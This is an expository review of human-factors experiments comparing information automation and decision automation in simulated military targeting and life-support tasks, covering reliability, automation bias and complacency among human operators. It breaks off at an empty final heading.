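# Choosing between information support and decision support when an automated aid is imperfect: evidence from command-and-control tasks

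## Information support, decision support and the meaning of reliability

Command and control is the military term for directing forces, which involves finding out where friendly and enemy units are, deciding what to do, and giving the orders. Much of this work now runs through software, which can either gather and organise the facts and leave the choice to the operator (information support) or recommend what to do (decision support). Both kinds of aid make errors, because sensors are noisy and algorithms leave things out. A designer choosing between them therefore needs to know how well people decide with each when its output is correct and when it is wrong, since people may decide well with an aid in the first case and badly in the second.

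A laboratory task in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the choice between information support and decision support. Participants saw a map with three enemy units, three friendly battalions, six friendly artillery units and one friendly headquarters. They had ten seconds to name the most dangerous enemy and the friendly unit that should engage it. Enemies closer to headquarters counted as more dangerous. Only artillery could engage, and only enemies within 20 km. The friendly unit closest to an enemy had priority, and closeness to headquarters broke ties. There were 18 possible pairs of enemy and artillery unit, so anyone who tried to compare them all would have a little over half a second for each.

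Software could plot the units, measure the distances, recommend a pair such as "E2-A3" (enemy 2, artillery unit 3), or send the order to the artillery without waiting for human approval.

### Four stages, and levels within each

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a standard model of the points where automation can enter a task. It has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. In the artillery task, the first stage is plotting the units' positions on the map, the second is working out the distances and which enemies are in range, the third is choosing one pair, and the fourth is issuing the order.

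The level of automation is the machine's share of the work at each stage, which can range from none to all of it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) adapts an older ten-level scale from Sheridan for air defence. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it lists all the possible actions, at level 3 it narrows the list to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 the operator has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 upward the computer acts first, and the levels differ in whether it tells the operator afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the operator altogether.

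Nearly every step on that scale concerns choosing or acting, so a program that measures distances very well but recommends nothing has no place on it. The four-stage model can classify such a program because it gives each stage its own level. In the artillery task, a tool that does not pick a pair could still have a low or high level of analysis. At a low level, it might measure the distance between two units the operator clicks on. At a high level, it might compute all 18 distances and mark every pair more than 20 km apart.

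Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, group the first two stages as information automation and the last two as decision automation. Information automation gathers, organises or analyses data and leaves the operator to evaluate the options and choose between them. Decision automation ranks, narrows or selects the options, or recommends an action; at the fourth stage it may also carry out the action. Parasuraman et al. advise that the level of information automation can be very high, but that decision automation should stay moderate unless its algorithms are very highly reliable, which they think is rarely the case.

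### A fielded example: THAAD

Real systems seldom have the same level of automation at every stage. The US Army's Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) system shoots down ballistic missiles in the last phase of their flight, and Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo rate its automation as relatively high at the first three stages and low at the fourth.

*Theater High Altitude Area Defense System*, a US Army manual chapter written under the system's earlier name and before the Army fielded it, describes what the machine does at each stage. The radar handles acquisition and part of the analysis. It detects an object, verifies that the detection is of interest and starts a track, then classifies the object as a ballistic missile, an air-breathing threat (such as an aircraft or cruise missile) or something else, and predicts where a missile will land. Software then works out which missiles endanger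 which defended sites, and how many are heading for each. The third stage is the artillery task on a much larger scale, with the machine choosing the pairs. The software examines combinations of launcher and target, looks for intercept points that make the best use of the system without overloading the radar, and selects the set of pairings that comes closest to meeting its criteria. It repeats this process at fixed intervals or when the situation changes.

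People enter the process at the commitment to fire. In *Fort Sill trains THAAD batteries*, McIntyre (2017) reports how Jennifer Burns, then chief of THAAD instruction at the Army's air defence school, described it. She said that "we" in fire control decide whether an incoming missile is a threat and, if it is, commit to the engagement. Directions then go to the radar, the launcher and the interceptor. Burns thus assigns to the crew the threat evaluation that the manual assigns to the system. The two accounts are consistent if the crew accepts or rejects an evaluation that the software has already made, which would put them in much the same position as the participant looking at "E2-A3".

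The "low" rating for the fourth stage is also a little coarse, because it describes only who commits to firing. After the crew commits, the radar tracks the interceptor and passes it guidance, and the Missile Defense Agency's *Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD)* describes a fire control component that "plans and executes intercept solutions". One stage can contain a human decision followed by a great deal of machine work, so anyone classifying an aid has to say which part the label refers to.

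The level of automation can also change while a system is running. Patriot, the Army's older missile-defence system, has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, and an operator who switches from the first to the second hands control to the computer. Hawley and colleagues report that in both Gulf wars Patriot engaged ballistic missiles successfully in a fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring. They also report that it engaged friendly forces an unacceptable number of times, which they trace to misclassified tracks. Misclassification is an error of analysis, the second stage, and it caused harm because the later stages acted on it. An operator who still had to evaluate the options and choose would have provided a different check on such an error.

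### A test for borderline aids

Many displays are hard to classify by stage alone. A list of possible engagements, for example, looks like information but is also a list of possible actions. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo note that decision automation assigns values to the possible courses of action, while information automation typically does not. Displays can therefore be classified by whether they mark any option as better than another.

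An unranked list of enemy-artillery pairs with their distances counts as information automation. The operator can see that one pair is 6 km apart and another 14 km, but still has to apply the rules. Ranking the same pairs from best to worst makes the list decision automation, even though it contains every option and the operator can still pick the last. A list of only the top three goes further because it also hides options, and showing a single best pair goes further still. Ericka Rovira and colleagues compared these four formats in a 2007 experiment on a closely related task.

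Under this test, an aid's classification depends on what its output does in the task more than on how the display is labelled. Sorting a list by distance is a convenience when distance is one consideration among many. In the artillery task, however, the nearest friendly unit has priority for engaging an enemy, so a list sorted by distance comes close to a ranking of the options, and an operator under time pressure will probably read it as one. Similarly, a filter that hides pairs more than 20 km apart only applies a rule that the operator would have to apply anyway, but a filter that hides permitted pairs because they look unpromising is decision automation, because it narrows the operator's real options.

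Threat labels are the hardest to classify. A predicted impact point is information. The word "threat" beside a track is formally analysis, but where standing orders are to engage every threat, the label leaves the operator almost nothing to decide. For design and testing, it is safer to treat such a label as a recommendation.

### What "80 percent reliable" can mean

Reliability is the share of cases in which the aid's output is correct. An aid that recommends the right pair on 160 of 200 trials is 80 percent reliable. Reliability describes how the aid performs in use, which depends on more than the quality of its algorithm. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that noisy sensor data can produce wrong advice from a faultless algorithm. Reliability also differs from the success rate of the whole system. The Missile Defense Agency counts 17 intercepts in 17 attempts for THAAD, which shows how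 well the interceptors hit their targets but not how often the software would classify an ambiguous track correctly.

A single percentage also doesn't show what kinds of error an aid makes. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo list incorrect recommendations, missed alerts and false alarms among the imperfections a designer has to consider. An aid that sorts events from non-events can fail to flag a real event (a miss) or issue an alert when there is no event (a false alarm). Incorrect recommendations come from aids that choose among options, such as the one that prints "E2-A3".

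Different aids can have the same reliability score. Suppose 100 aircraft approach and 20 are hostile. Three different alarms could each score 80 percent, and so could a separate aid that recommends an engagement on each of 100 trials.

| Aid | Misses | False alarms | Wrong choices | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm that never sounds | 20 | 0 | does not apply | 80 |
| Alarm that sounds too easily | 0 | 20 | does not apply | 80 |
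| Alarm with both faults | 10 | 10 | does not apply | 80 |
| Engagement recommender | does not apply | does not apply | 20 | 80 |

The first alarm is useless, and it scores 80 percent only because most of the aircraft are harmless. The second catches every hostile aircraft, but only 20 of its 40 alerts are correct. An operator would do well to trust its silence completely and its alerts only half the time, but could not learn either from the 80 percent figure. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, call the two tendencies "miss prone" and "false alarm prone".

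Reliability also depends on the mix of aircraft. The second alarm sounds for every hostile aircraft and for a quarter of the harmless ones. If 60 of the 100 aircraft were hostile instead of 20, it would give 10 false alarms, and its reliability would rise to 90 percent without any change to the software. A reliability measured in one exercise may therefore not hold in another with a different mix.

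Wrong choices also differ in how serious they are. A recommender might select the second-nearest artillery unit, which could still do the job, or a battalion, which the rules forbid from engaging. An experiment that scores each answer as right or wrong counts these errors as equal, although a commander would consider the second one worse.

### Trials, baselines and reliance

Reliability describes the aid, not the performance of the operator who uses it. The operator has one accuracy on correct-advice trials, in which the aid's output is right, and another on wrong-advice trials, in which it is wrong. (Papers often call these "reliable" and "unreliable" trials, which invites confusion with the aid's reliability over all cases.) The operator's overall accuracy combines the two in proportion to the aid's reliability. An operator who accepts every recommendation from an 80 percent reliable aid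 will therefore have a respectable overall accuracy of 80 percent despite being wrong on every wrong-advice trial.

None of the three shows whether the aid was worth having. To judge that, researchers need a manual baseline, which is performance on the same task without the aid. People make mistakes unaided, so an error on a wrong-advice trial may not have been caused by the aid, and the error rate on those trials should be compared with the same people's error rate when they work alone. Participants in the study by Parasuraman and colleagues did 50 manual trials before they saw any recommendations, so any improvement from practice during the experiment would tend to make the aid look more helpful than it was.

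Verification means looking at the underlying data before accepting or rejecting the aid's output. In the same study, participants could click an "Information" button to see the distances between the recommended enemy, the recommended friendly unit and headquarters, and the experimenters could count these clicks. This was only a partial check, because the distances would show whether the recommended pair was out of range but not whether another pair was better. To find that out, participants had to go back to the map before the ten seconds ran out.

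Using an imperfect aid without checking every case can be sensible, especially when checking is slow and the operator alone would do worse. Over-reliance is following or trusting the aid more than its reliability warrants. It depends on what the operator believes about the aid, which may be inaccurate. The participants heard only that the recommendations were highly but not perfectly reliable, and had to judge from experience how reliable they were.

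Two narrower terms, automation bias and complacency, describe forms of over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an aid's output without using other available evidence. For example, an operator enters "E2-A3" because it is on the display, although the map shows a closer artillery unit. Complacency is insufficient checking of an aid that has usually worked, especially when other tasks compete for attention. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. In an air-defence post, automation bias could lead a crew to engage a friendly aircraft because the screen labels it hostile. Complacency could lead a crew to stop watching the raw radar picture because the alarm has always sounded in time, leaving them unprepared when it fails to sound.

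## The targeting experiment at 60 and 80 percent reliability

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) provides the most direct comparison of information automation and decision automation at different levels of reliability. Eighteen people worked on an earlier version of the artillery task, which the experimenters called a "sensor to shooter" simulation, after the chain from the sensor that finds a target to the weapon that engages it. Armies want that chain to be fast, so the speed of each decision mattered as well as its accuracy.

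Crocoll and Coury compared the two kinds of aid in an air-defence task in 1990, but at only one level of reliability, so they could not tell whether a more or less reliable aid would change the comparison. Rovira and her co-authors therefore made the aid correct on 80 percent of trials in one condition and 60 percent in the other. They also used three forms of decision automation instead of one, to see whether any drop in performance came from recommendations in general or from one way of presenting them.

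### The display, the second task and the measures

Parasuraman, with Barnes and Cosenzo, described the experiment again in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*. The display had three windows. The battlefield map was on the right, with the units coloured by type. A task window showed the aid's output, and participants entered their choice of pair there. The third window was a communications module.

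The communications module gave participants a second task to do while choosing targets. Leidheiser (2016), who adapted the simulation, describes his version of this task in *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency*. A call sign such as "Hunter-6" appeared at the top left of the screen, and every five seconds the program switched at random to another of 14 call signs. Participants had to click a button when a particular one appeared. A second task like this makes the laboratory a little more like a command post, where people can't give one map all their attention. It also provides a rough measure of spare attention, because people who find the main task hard tend to miss call signs.

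Rovira and her co-authors recorded how accurately and quickly participants made engagement decisions and how well they performed the second task. They also asked participants to rate their mental workload, their trust in the aid and their confidence in their own ability to do the task.

The aid came in the four formats already introduced. Information automation was the unranked list of pairs with their distances. The experimenters called the ranked list low decision automation, the top three medium, and the single best choice high. Participants made the final choice in every format, so even the high level was well short of full automation.

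### One trial, worked through

Parasuraman and colleagues printed the engagement rules in their 2012 study, so a reader can follow a trial step by step. The distances in this example, in kilometres, are invented.

| Enemy | To headquarters | To A1 | To A2 | To A3 | To A4 | To A5 | To A6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 30 | 9 | 15 | 36 | 38 | 39 | 44 |
| E2 | 15 | 33 | 30 | 8 | 30 | 10 | 25 |
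| E3 | 25 | 45 | 58 | 28 | 15 | 45 | 11 |

Suppose also that a friendly battalion, B1, is 5 km from E2.

The participant first looks for the most dangerous enemy, which is the one closest to headquarters. That is E2, at 15 km. B1 is the friendly unit nearest to E2, but battalions may not engage. Of the six artillery units, only A3 and A5 are within 20 km of E2. A3 is closer, so the answer is E2-A3. If A3 and A5 had been equally far from E2, the participant would have had to compare their distances to headquarters.

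The printed rules do not cover cases where the most dangerous enemy and the shortest distance indicate different pairs. This conflict does not arise in the example, because E2-A3 also has the shortest of the 18 distances. Without an aid, a participant has to judge all this by eye from coloured symbols on a map, and had ten seconds to do it in the 2012 version. A participant can easily misjudge which of two distances is shorter when one is 8 km and the other is 10 km.

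Suppose the software has A3 in the wrong place and calculates its distance from E2 as 18 km, while the map correctly shows 8 km. If the software ranks pairs first by how dangerous the enemy is and then by distance, the four formats would look like this.

| Format | Output with A3 in the right place | Output with A3 misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Information list | All 18 pairs, unranked, with E2-A3 at 8 km | All 18 pairs, unranked, with E2-A3 at 18 km |
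| Ranked list | All 18 pairs, with E2-A3 first | All 18 pairs, with E2-A5 first and E2-A3 second |
| Top three | E2-A3, E2-A5, E3-A6 | E2-A5, E2-A3, E3-A6 |
| Best choice | E2-A3 | E2-A5 |

In this case one bad measurement makes all four formats wrong, and only someone who looks at the map will find the right answer. A participant who applies the rules perfectly to the information list will still choose E2-A5. If the software instead measured every distance correctly but ranked the pairs badly, the error would affect the three decision formats but not the information list.

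The comparison depends heavily on what counts as a wrong-advice trial for an information list. An unranked list can be wrong only in its facts, while a recommendation can also be wrong in its ranking. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo write of "incorrect assessments" by the automation but do not describe what an error in the information list looked like. If the errors were mild, such as one wrong distance among many right ones, some of the advantage of information automation could come from having errors that were easier to recover from. A replication should use the same underlying fault in every format.

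### Results with correct and wrong advice

Correct advice made engagement decisions more accurate, and decision automation raised accuracy more than information automation did. Among the decision formats, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that the gain was smallest with the ranked list, larger with the top three choices, and largest with the single best choice. Correct decision automation also significantly shortened the time people took to decide. These results are expected, since each more automated format leaves the participant fewer pairs to compare.

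When the advice was wrong, however, accuracy at 80 percent reliability was lower under all three decision formats than under information automation.

The ranked list is the most informative of the three because it left out no options, yet performance still suffered. A person shown only "E2-A5" could easily accept a bad recommendation, since the screen offers no alternatives apart from the map. The ranked list's results suggest that a bad ordering can mislead people even when they can see every option.

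Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo advise keeping decision automation at a moderate level, which is meant to leave room for the operator's input. All three decision formats left that room, but wrong advice still reduced accuracy in each, so their guidance is harder to apply than it sounds. The experiment supports a warning about recommendations, but it does not identify a moderate level at which wrong advice stops reducing accuracy.

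The contrast between information and decision automation was weaker at 60 percent reliability. Rovira and her co-authors report that wrong advice hurt performance under both at that level. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe the results slightly differently. They say that wrong advice hurt performance only under decision automation, and that this effect was more prominent at 80 percent than at 60. The safest reading is that information automation had a clear advantage on wrong-advice trials at 80 percent but may not have had the same advantage at 60.

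The more reliable aid produced the sharper contrast. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute this to over-reliance, which grows when errors are rare. Earlier work by Wickens and Dixon also suggested that operators depend on an imperfect aid once its reliability is above about 70 percent, which is why Leidheiser chose 80 percent for his own study. Participants with the 60 percent aid, which was below that threshold, may have been closer to ignoring it.

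The size of these effects is harder to determine than their direction. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* graphs the accuracies but gives no mean for any combination of format and reliability. It reports that accuracy "declined drastically" with wrong recommendations, which could mean a fall of 10 points or of 40. It also omits the order of the conditions and whether the same participants used both the 60 and the 80 percent aid. Order matters because someone who has just used a poor aid is likely to trust the next one less. With 18 participants, small differences among the three decision formats would be uncertain even if the means were available.

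### A larger loss on wrong advice is not a lower total

Overall accuracy with each aid depends on how much the aid helps on trials with correct advice, how much it hurts on trials with wrong advice, and how many trials of each kind there are. Neither half of the result shows which aid leads to more correct decisions overall.

Suppose that, compared with information automation, a recommendation raises accuracy by 5 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 15 points when it is wrong. (These numbers are made up.) At 80 percent reliability, the recommendation adds 4 correct decisions over the 80 trials in every 100 where it is right and loses 3 over the 20 where it is wrong. That is a net gain of one, even though the loss per trial is three times the gain. At 60 percent reliability, the same aid would add 3 correct decisions and lose 6.

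Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo draw a stronger conclusion than this supports, that people do better with information support whenever an aid is right most of the time but not always. Their evidence shows this only for cases where the automation is wrong. By their own account, people do better with decision automation when it is right, which at 80 percent reliability is four times as often. The stronger conclusion may still be sensible for a commander who regards one attack on a friendly unit as worse than several slow or second-best engagements, but then it rests on how serious the errors are, not on the number of correct decisions.

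### Ten minutes and thirty minutes

A possible objection to short laboratory trials is that over-reliance might take a long time to develop, or might just be tiredness. McGarry, Rovira and Parasuraman examined this in 2003 using imperfect information and decision automation in a simulated battlefield engagement task that lasted either 10 or 30 minutes. They measured both stress and performance.

Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of target selection more under decision automation than under information automation. This difference appeared in both the ten-minute and the half-hour sessions.

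Wrong advice slowed people more under decision automation than under information automation, but only in the 30-minute task. This delay is separate from any loss of accuracy, because a person who notices that a recommendation is wrong still has to abandon it and work out the answer from the map. An operator could correct every error and still lose seconds that matter in air defence. The difference would not have shown up in a test that scored only accuracy or lasted only ten minutes.

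Participants also reported more stress in the longer automated conditions. McGarry and her co-authors point out that an imperfect aid can add to both workload and stress, because the operator has to deal with uncertainty about the aid on top of the task. People often justify aids by saying they reduce both. Thirty minutes is still much shorter than a military watch, and the experiment can't show whether the slowing and the stress would level off or keep growing over several hours.

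### The 2012 study of 100 people

The 2012 study by Parasuraman and colleagues provides the numbers missing from accounts of the earlier work, but only for decision automation. It used the single-best-choice format and compared no aid, an aid that was always correct, and an aid that was correct 80 percent of the time.

The study tested whether variants of the DBH gene affect how well people cope with wrong advice from the aid. The gene codes for an enzyme that converts dopamine into norepinephrine, and the enzyme is more active in people with some variants than in others. Parasuraman and colleagues expected people with low enzyme activity to cope better because they should have more dopamine relative to norepinephrine in the prefrontal cortex. From 795 genotyped adults, they selected 100 participants aged 18 to 28, 50 with two variants associated with low activity and 50 with the variants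 associated with high activity. Each participant did 20 practice trials without the aid, and anyone who got fewer than 70 percent right did another 20.

| Percentage of correct decisions | Low-activity group | High-activity group |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, 50 trials | 83.9 | 82.5 |
| Aid always correct, 50 trials | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Aid 80 percent reliable, all 200 trials | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Of these, 160 correct-advice trials | 90.8 | 90.6 |
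| Of these, 40 wrong-advice trials | 86.5 | 75.4 |

The last three rows show how accuracy when the aid was right and accuracy when it was wrong combine into accuracy over all trials. For the high-activity group, 80 percent of 90.6 plus 20 percent of 75.4 gives an overall accuracy of 87.6. That is about 5 points above the manual baseline, although accuracy when the aid was wrong was about 7 points below it. A reader who saw only one of these two figures would therefore conclude that the imperfect aid was a success or that it was harmful, depending on the figure.

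At their manual accuracy, members of the high-activity group would have made about 28 errors on the 160 trials with correct advice and 7 on the 40 with wrong advice. With the aid, they made about 15 and 10, so the recommendations prevented about 13 errors and added 3. In this study, a single recommendation that was correct 80 percent of the time led to more correct decisions than no aid, even in the group that handled wrong advice badly.

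The low-activity group did better still, with 86.5 percent accuracy on wrong-advice trials, compared with 83.9 percent on manual trials. Practice probably explains part of this improvement, because the manual trials came first. Many researchers measure automation bias as the difference in accuracy between correct-advice and wrong-advice trials. On that measure the group shows a bias of about 4 points, even though its accuracy stayed above the manual baseline.

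Both groups were also more accurate than the aid, and they found the right answer on at least three-quarters of the trials where its advice was wrong. So they were mostly doing the task themselves, with the recommendation as one influence on their answers. This is a milder result than the "drastic" decline in the 2007 experiment. The studies vary in too many ways to explain why the results differ, and the size of the gap is unknown without the earlier experiment's means.

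People also scored lower on trials with correct advice once the aid had begun to make mistakes. They scored about 94 percent with the always-correct aid, but about 91 percent on the correct-advice trials of the 80 percent reliable aid. Some of them may have started to reject good recommendations. If so, unreliability also lowers performance when the aid is right, an effect that can't be seen by comparing only wrong-advice trials. Tiredness could also have produced the drop, since the 200 trials with the imperfect aid came last. Even with the always-correct aid, participants made mistakes on about 6 percent of trials, although they could have scored perfectly by copying its recommendations.

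### Who checked, and when

Clicks on the "Information" button measured how often participants checked the aid's advice. Both groups hardly ever clicked it with the always-correct aid, and rarely clicked it with the 80 percent reliable aid when the advice was correct. When that aid's advice was wrong, the low-activity group clicked more than twice as often as the high-activity group.

Participants saw no label identifying the wrong-advice trials. For them to check more often on those trials, something must have made them suspicious before they clicked, most likely the map. A participant who had already noticed A3 next to E2 would be puzzled by "E2-A5" and press the button. The click would then partly reflect an existing doubt, and making the button bigger or easier to reach would not necessarily give other people the same doubt.

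The decision times fit this. Participants decided faster with the aid than without it, and more slowly when its advice was wrong than when it was correct, presumably because some of them stopped to work out the answer. But when the advice was wrong, the low-activity group was faster and more accurate than the high-activity group, so its greater accuracy did not come from taking more time.

Trust followed a similar pattern. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each automated condition. Both groups trusted the perfect aid highly and about equally, but the low-activity group trusted the imperfect aid less than the high-activity group did. People who trusted the aid more checked it less (a correlation of −0.64). Because participants gave their ratings at the end of each condition, it is unclear whether low trust led them to check or whether checking and finding errors lowered their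 trust.

### Limits of the 2012 comparison

Every participant went through the conditions in the same order: manual, then the always-correct aid, then the 80 percent aid. Practice could have raised the later scores, but the order could also have increased over-reliance. The experimenters warned participants that the aid was not perfect, then gave them 50 correct recommendations in a row. When the first wrong one appeared, participants had some reason to think the warning was a formality. A group that used the imperfect aid first might have checked more from the start. Practice would raise accuracy when the advice was wrong and over-reliance would lower it, and this design cannot separate the two effects.

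The study had no information-only condition. The "Information" button covered only the recommended pair, so it was a way to check the advice rather than a separate form of support. The figures of 87.6 and 89.9 percent can therefore show that an 80 percent reliable recommendation beat working alone on this task, but not whether an unranked list of distances would have done better. A designer choosing between the two forms of support would need that second comparison.

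The genetic grouping needs replication before anyone relies on it, as Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge. They call their sample of 100 people fairly small. They selected people at the two genetic extremes, so the difference between the groups is probably larger than it would be among people chosen at random. They also mention that pooled analyses of COMT, another gene that influences dopamine, have found rather weak and inconsistent links with working memory and executive function. The paper reports no significant difference between the groups in accuracy across the three conditions, but the *F* value it gives, 4.1, is just above the usual 5 percent threshold of about 3.9.

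Two groups were nearly equal in accuracy without the aid, and nearly equal when its advice was correct, but they were 11 points apart when the advice was wrong. This difference is useful to know about whatever its cause, because neither a manual test nor a demonstration with correct advice would have shown which group would do worse.

### Later versions with both kinds of aid

Leidheiser included information automation in the comparison again and randomised the order of the two kinds of aid. All the participants, 46 students and 44 people aged 65 to 75, used both. Each aid was 80 percent reliable over 80 trials, so each participant saw 16 trials with wrong advice from each. The information table showed all nine possible pairs, grouped by enemy, while the decision table showed the best three, with the shortest distance at the top.

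Leidheiser treated high accuracy with correct advice and low accuracy with wrong advice as a sign of complacency. On that measure, both age groups were more complacent with decision automation than with information automation. This agrees with the 2007 result at 80 percent. Practice is not a good explanation for the difference, because the order was random. But the decision table was shorter as well as ranked, so the result does not isolate the effect of ranking. People may have relied on the table partly because three lines are quicker to read than nine. The 2007 experiment used a fully ranked list, so it is better evidence on the effect of ranking.

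Leidheiser expected working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, to explain who became complacent, but differences in working memory capacity did not predict complacency. Older adults were also not significantly more complacent than students. Parasuraman and colleagues favoured working memory as the link between the DBH gene and performance, but they had no working memory scores for their 100 participants. Leidheiser's result does not support that explanation, though he notes that it does not rule out a role for working memory.

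In *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults' Performance*, Textor (2020) used a taxi-dispatching task instead of a military one. Younger and older adults worked with an information display, a medium level of decision automation or a high one, under low or high workload. Textor suspected that earlier studies of older adults had missed the harm done by wrong advice because the task was easy, the decision aid was only moderately strong, and the military setting was unfamiliar to civilians.

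Both age groups did worse when the automation was wrong, and the older adults did not suffer more than the younger ones. But this pattern appeared only under low workload. This is hard to reconcile with the usual account of complacency, in which people check less when other tasks compete for their attention, so wrong advice should have been more damaging under high workload. The harm from a wrong recommendation at one workload is therefore a poor predictor of the harm at another, and an aid meant for both quiet and busy periods needs testing in both.

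## Why operators follow wrong recommendations from a usually correct aid

The usual explanation of over-reliance is that operators expect an aid to be more reliable after it has repeatedly been right, so they check it less. A participant who has accepted twenty good recommendations in a row has little reason to use part of a ten-second trial to compare distances on the map. When a rare wrong recommendation appears, the participant has no independent answer to compare it with, and a wrong pair such as "E2-A5" looks just like the correct pairs that came before it.

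An unranked list of distances interrupts this sequence because it contains no recommendation to accept. To enter a pair, the participant has to apply the engagement rules, which requires looking at the data that people can skip when they are given a recommendation.

Experiments support some parts of this account better than others. The evidence that trust builds up slowly is weak, and people often follow wrong advice even after opening all the data that contradicts it.

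### One wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded which data participants opened before accepting an aid's advice. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault set off the alarm, they had to identify the cause, send the right repair order and control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

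The 56 participants, all engineering students, worked in four groups of 14. One group had no aid, and the other three had aids with different degrees of automation. The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, and it is higher when the machine handles later stages of the task or has more authority at each stage. One aid only named the fault, another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated one carried out those actions once the participant approved. All three gave the same diagnosis. Participants verified it by clicking on gauges and graphs, each of which then stayed visible for ten seconds. Most faults needed two to four readings, and the hardest also needed some control actions to tell two possible causes apart.

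The experimenters warned participants that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours before misdiagnosing one.

| Group | Got the last fault wrong |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, list and automatic execution | 5 of 14 |

Until then, the aids had helped participants diagnose nearly all of the 18 faults correctly, compared with 91 percent for the unaided group. Thirteen of the 14 unaided participants identified the last fault, so it was not especially hard, and the aid probably caused most of the 18 errors that the other groups made on it.

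### Checking without noticing

Of the 18 participants who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong, and seven had not. Incomplete checking therefore does not explain most of these errors. Aided participants as a whole kept opening about 93 percent of the strictly necessary readings from block to block, and gave up only those that were useful but not essential.

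People who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual, as if the readings had confirmed the diagnosis.

Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out what such people had taken in. It used 88 new participants and only the most automated aid. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, the simulation stopped and a questionnaire asked which readings the participant had opened and what they showed. Eleven people had followed the wrong diagnosis, by three routes:

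| Route | People |
|---|---|
| Incomplete checking: did not open all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Looking without taking in: opened them all but could not report them correctly | 4 |
| Discounting: could report the contradiction but followed the aid anyway | 1 |

Three of the four people who checked the readings without taking them in remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the real flow was much lower. The one person who discounted the evidence could not give a clear reason for doing so. Among the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

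Eleven errors are too few to say how common each route is. The questionnaire also came after the decision, so some people may have read the gauge correctly and then remembered it wrongly because they had just accepted a diagnosis. The viewing times from the first experiment make it less likely that faulty memory is the whole explanation. Either way, a record of an operator opening the right window is weak evidence that they verified the recommendation, as are the button clicks in the 2012 targeting study.

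These results fit an account based on attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. They also attribute most automation bias to attention, and only a minority of it to operators deliberately choosing the aid's answer over contrary evidence. Experience with the task therefore does not by itself protect a crew from complacency or automation bias.

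### What a single failure teaches

The second experiment also tested whether a longer run of success makes people more likely to follow wrong advice. Participants saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final, wrong one. Half of them had also seen the aid fail once at the start.

| Correct diagnoses before the last one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 |
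| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The length of the run made no significant difference, and among people who had never seen a failure, errors were if anything rarer after the longer run. Having seen a failure did matter, as 2 of the 44 people who had seen one followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

In the longer sessions, people who had seen the early failure opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent for the others. Their trust ratings fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking at a high rate even after that. This also helps explain why practice does not eliminate complacency. People who practice with an aid that works see only more successes, so training probably needs to include failures.

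However, the early-failure result does not explain the targeting experiments. With an 80 percent reliable aid, participants saw a failure about once every five trials, and many still did worse when the advice was wrong. Time pressure is a plausible reason. In the capsule task, people could take 20 or 30 seconds to check a diagnosis. In the 2012 version of the artillery task, they had ten seconds for everything, so even a suspicious participant could not check much.

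### Wrong advice and missing advice

After an aid has been right many times in a row, an operator might handle its first failure badly just because they have stopped paying close attention to the task. If so, it should matter little whether the aid gives a wrong answer or none. Wickens and colleagues tested this in a process-control simulation. Participants in the aided groups first completed several trials with a perfect aid. Then, without warning, one group lost the aid and another received wrong advice from it. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

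Wrong advice and missing advice both slowed diagnosis, lowered accuracy and raised workload. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, while missing advice led to slower diagnoses. Both groups had the same history of success, so they should have been equally out of practice when the failure came, and the extra loss of accuracy must come from the wrong advice itself.

The comparison leaves two possible explanations for that extra loss. Operators may be drawn towards the wrong answer, or they may not realise that anything has gone wrong. An operator who sees an empty panel knows that the work is now manual, whereas wrong advice appears in the same format as the correct advice before it. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need a group that sees a wrong recommendation together with a warning that the aid may have failed.

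### How people learn an aid's reliability

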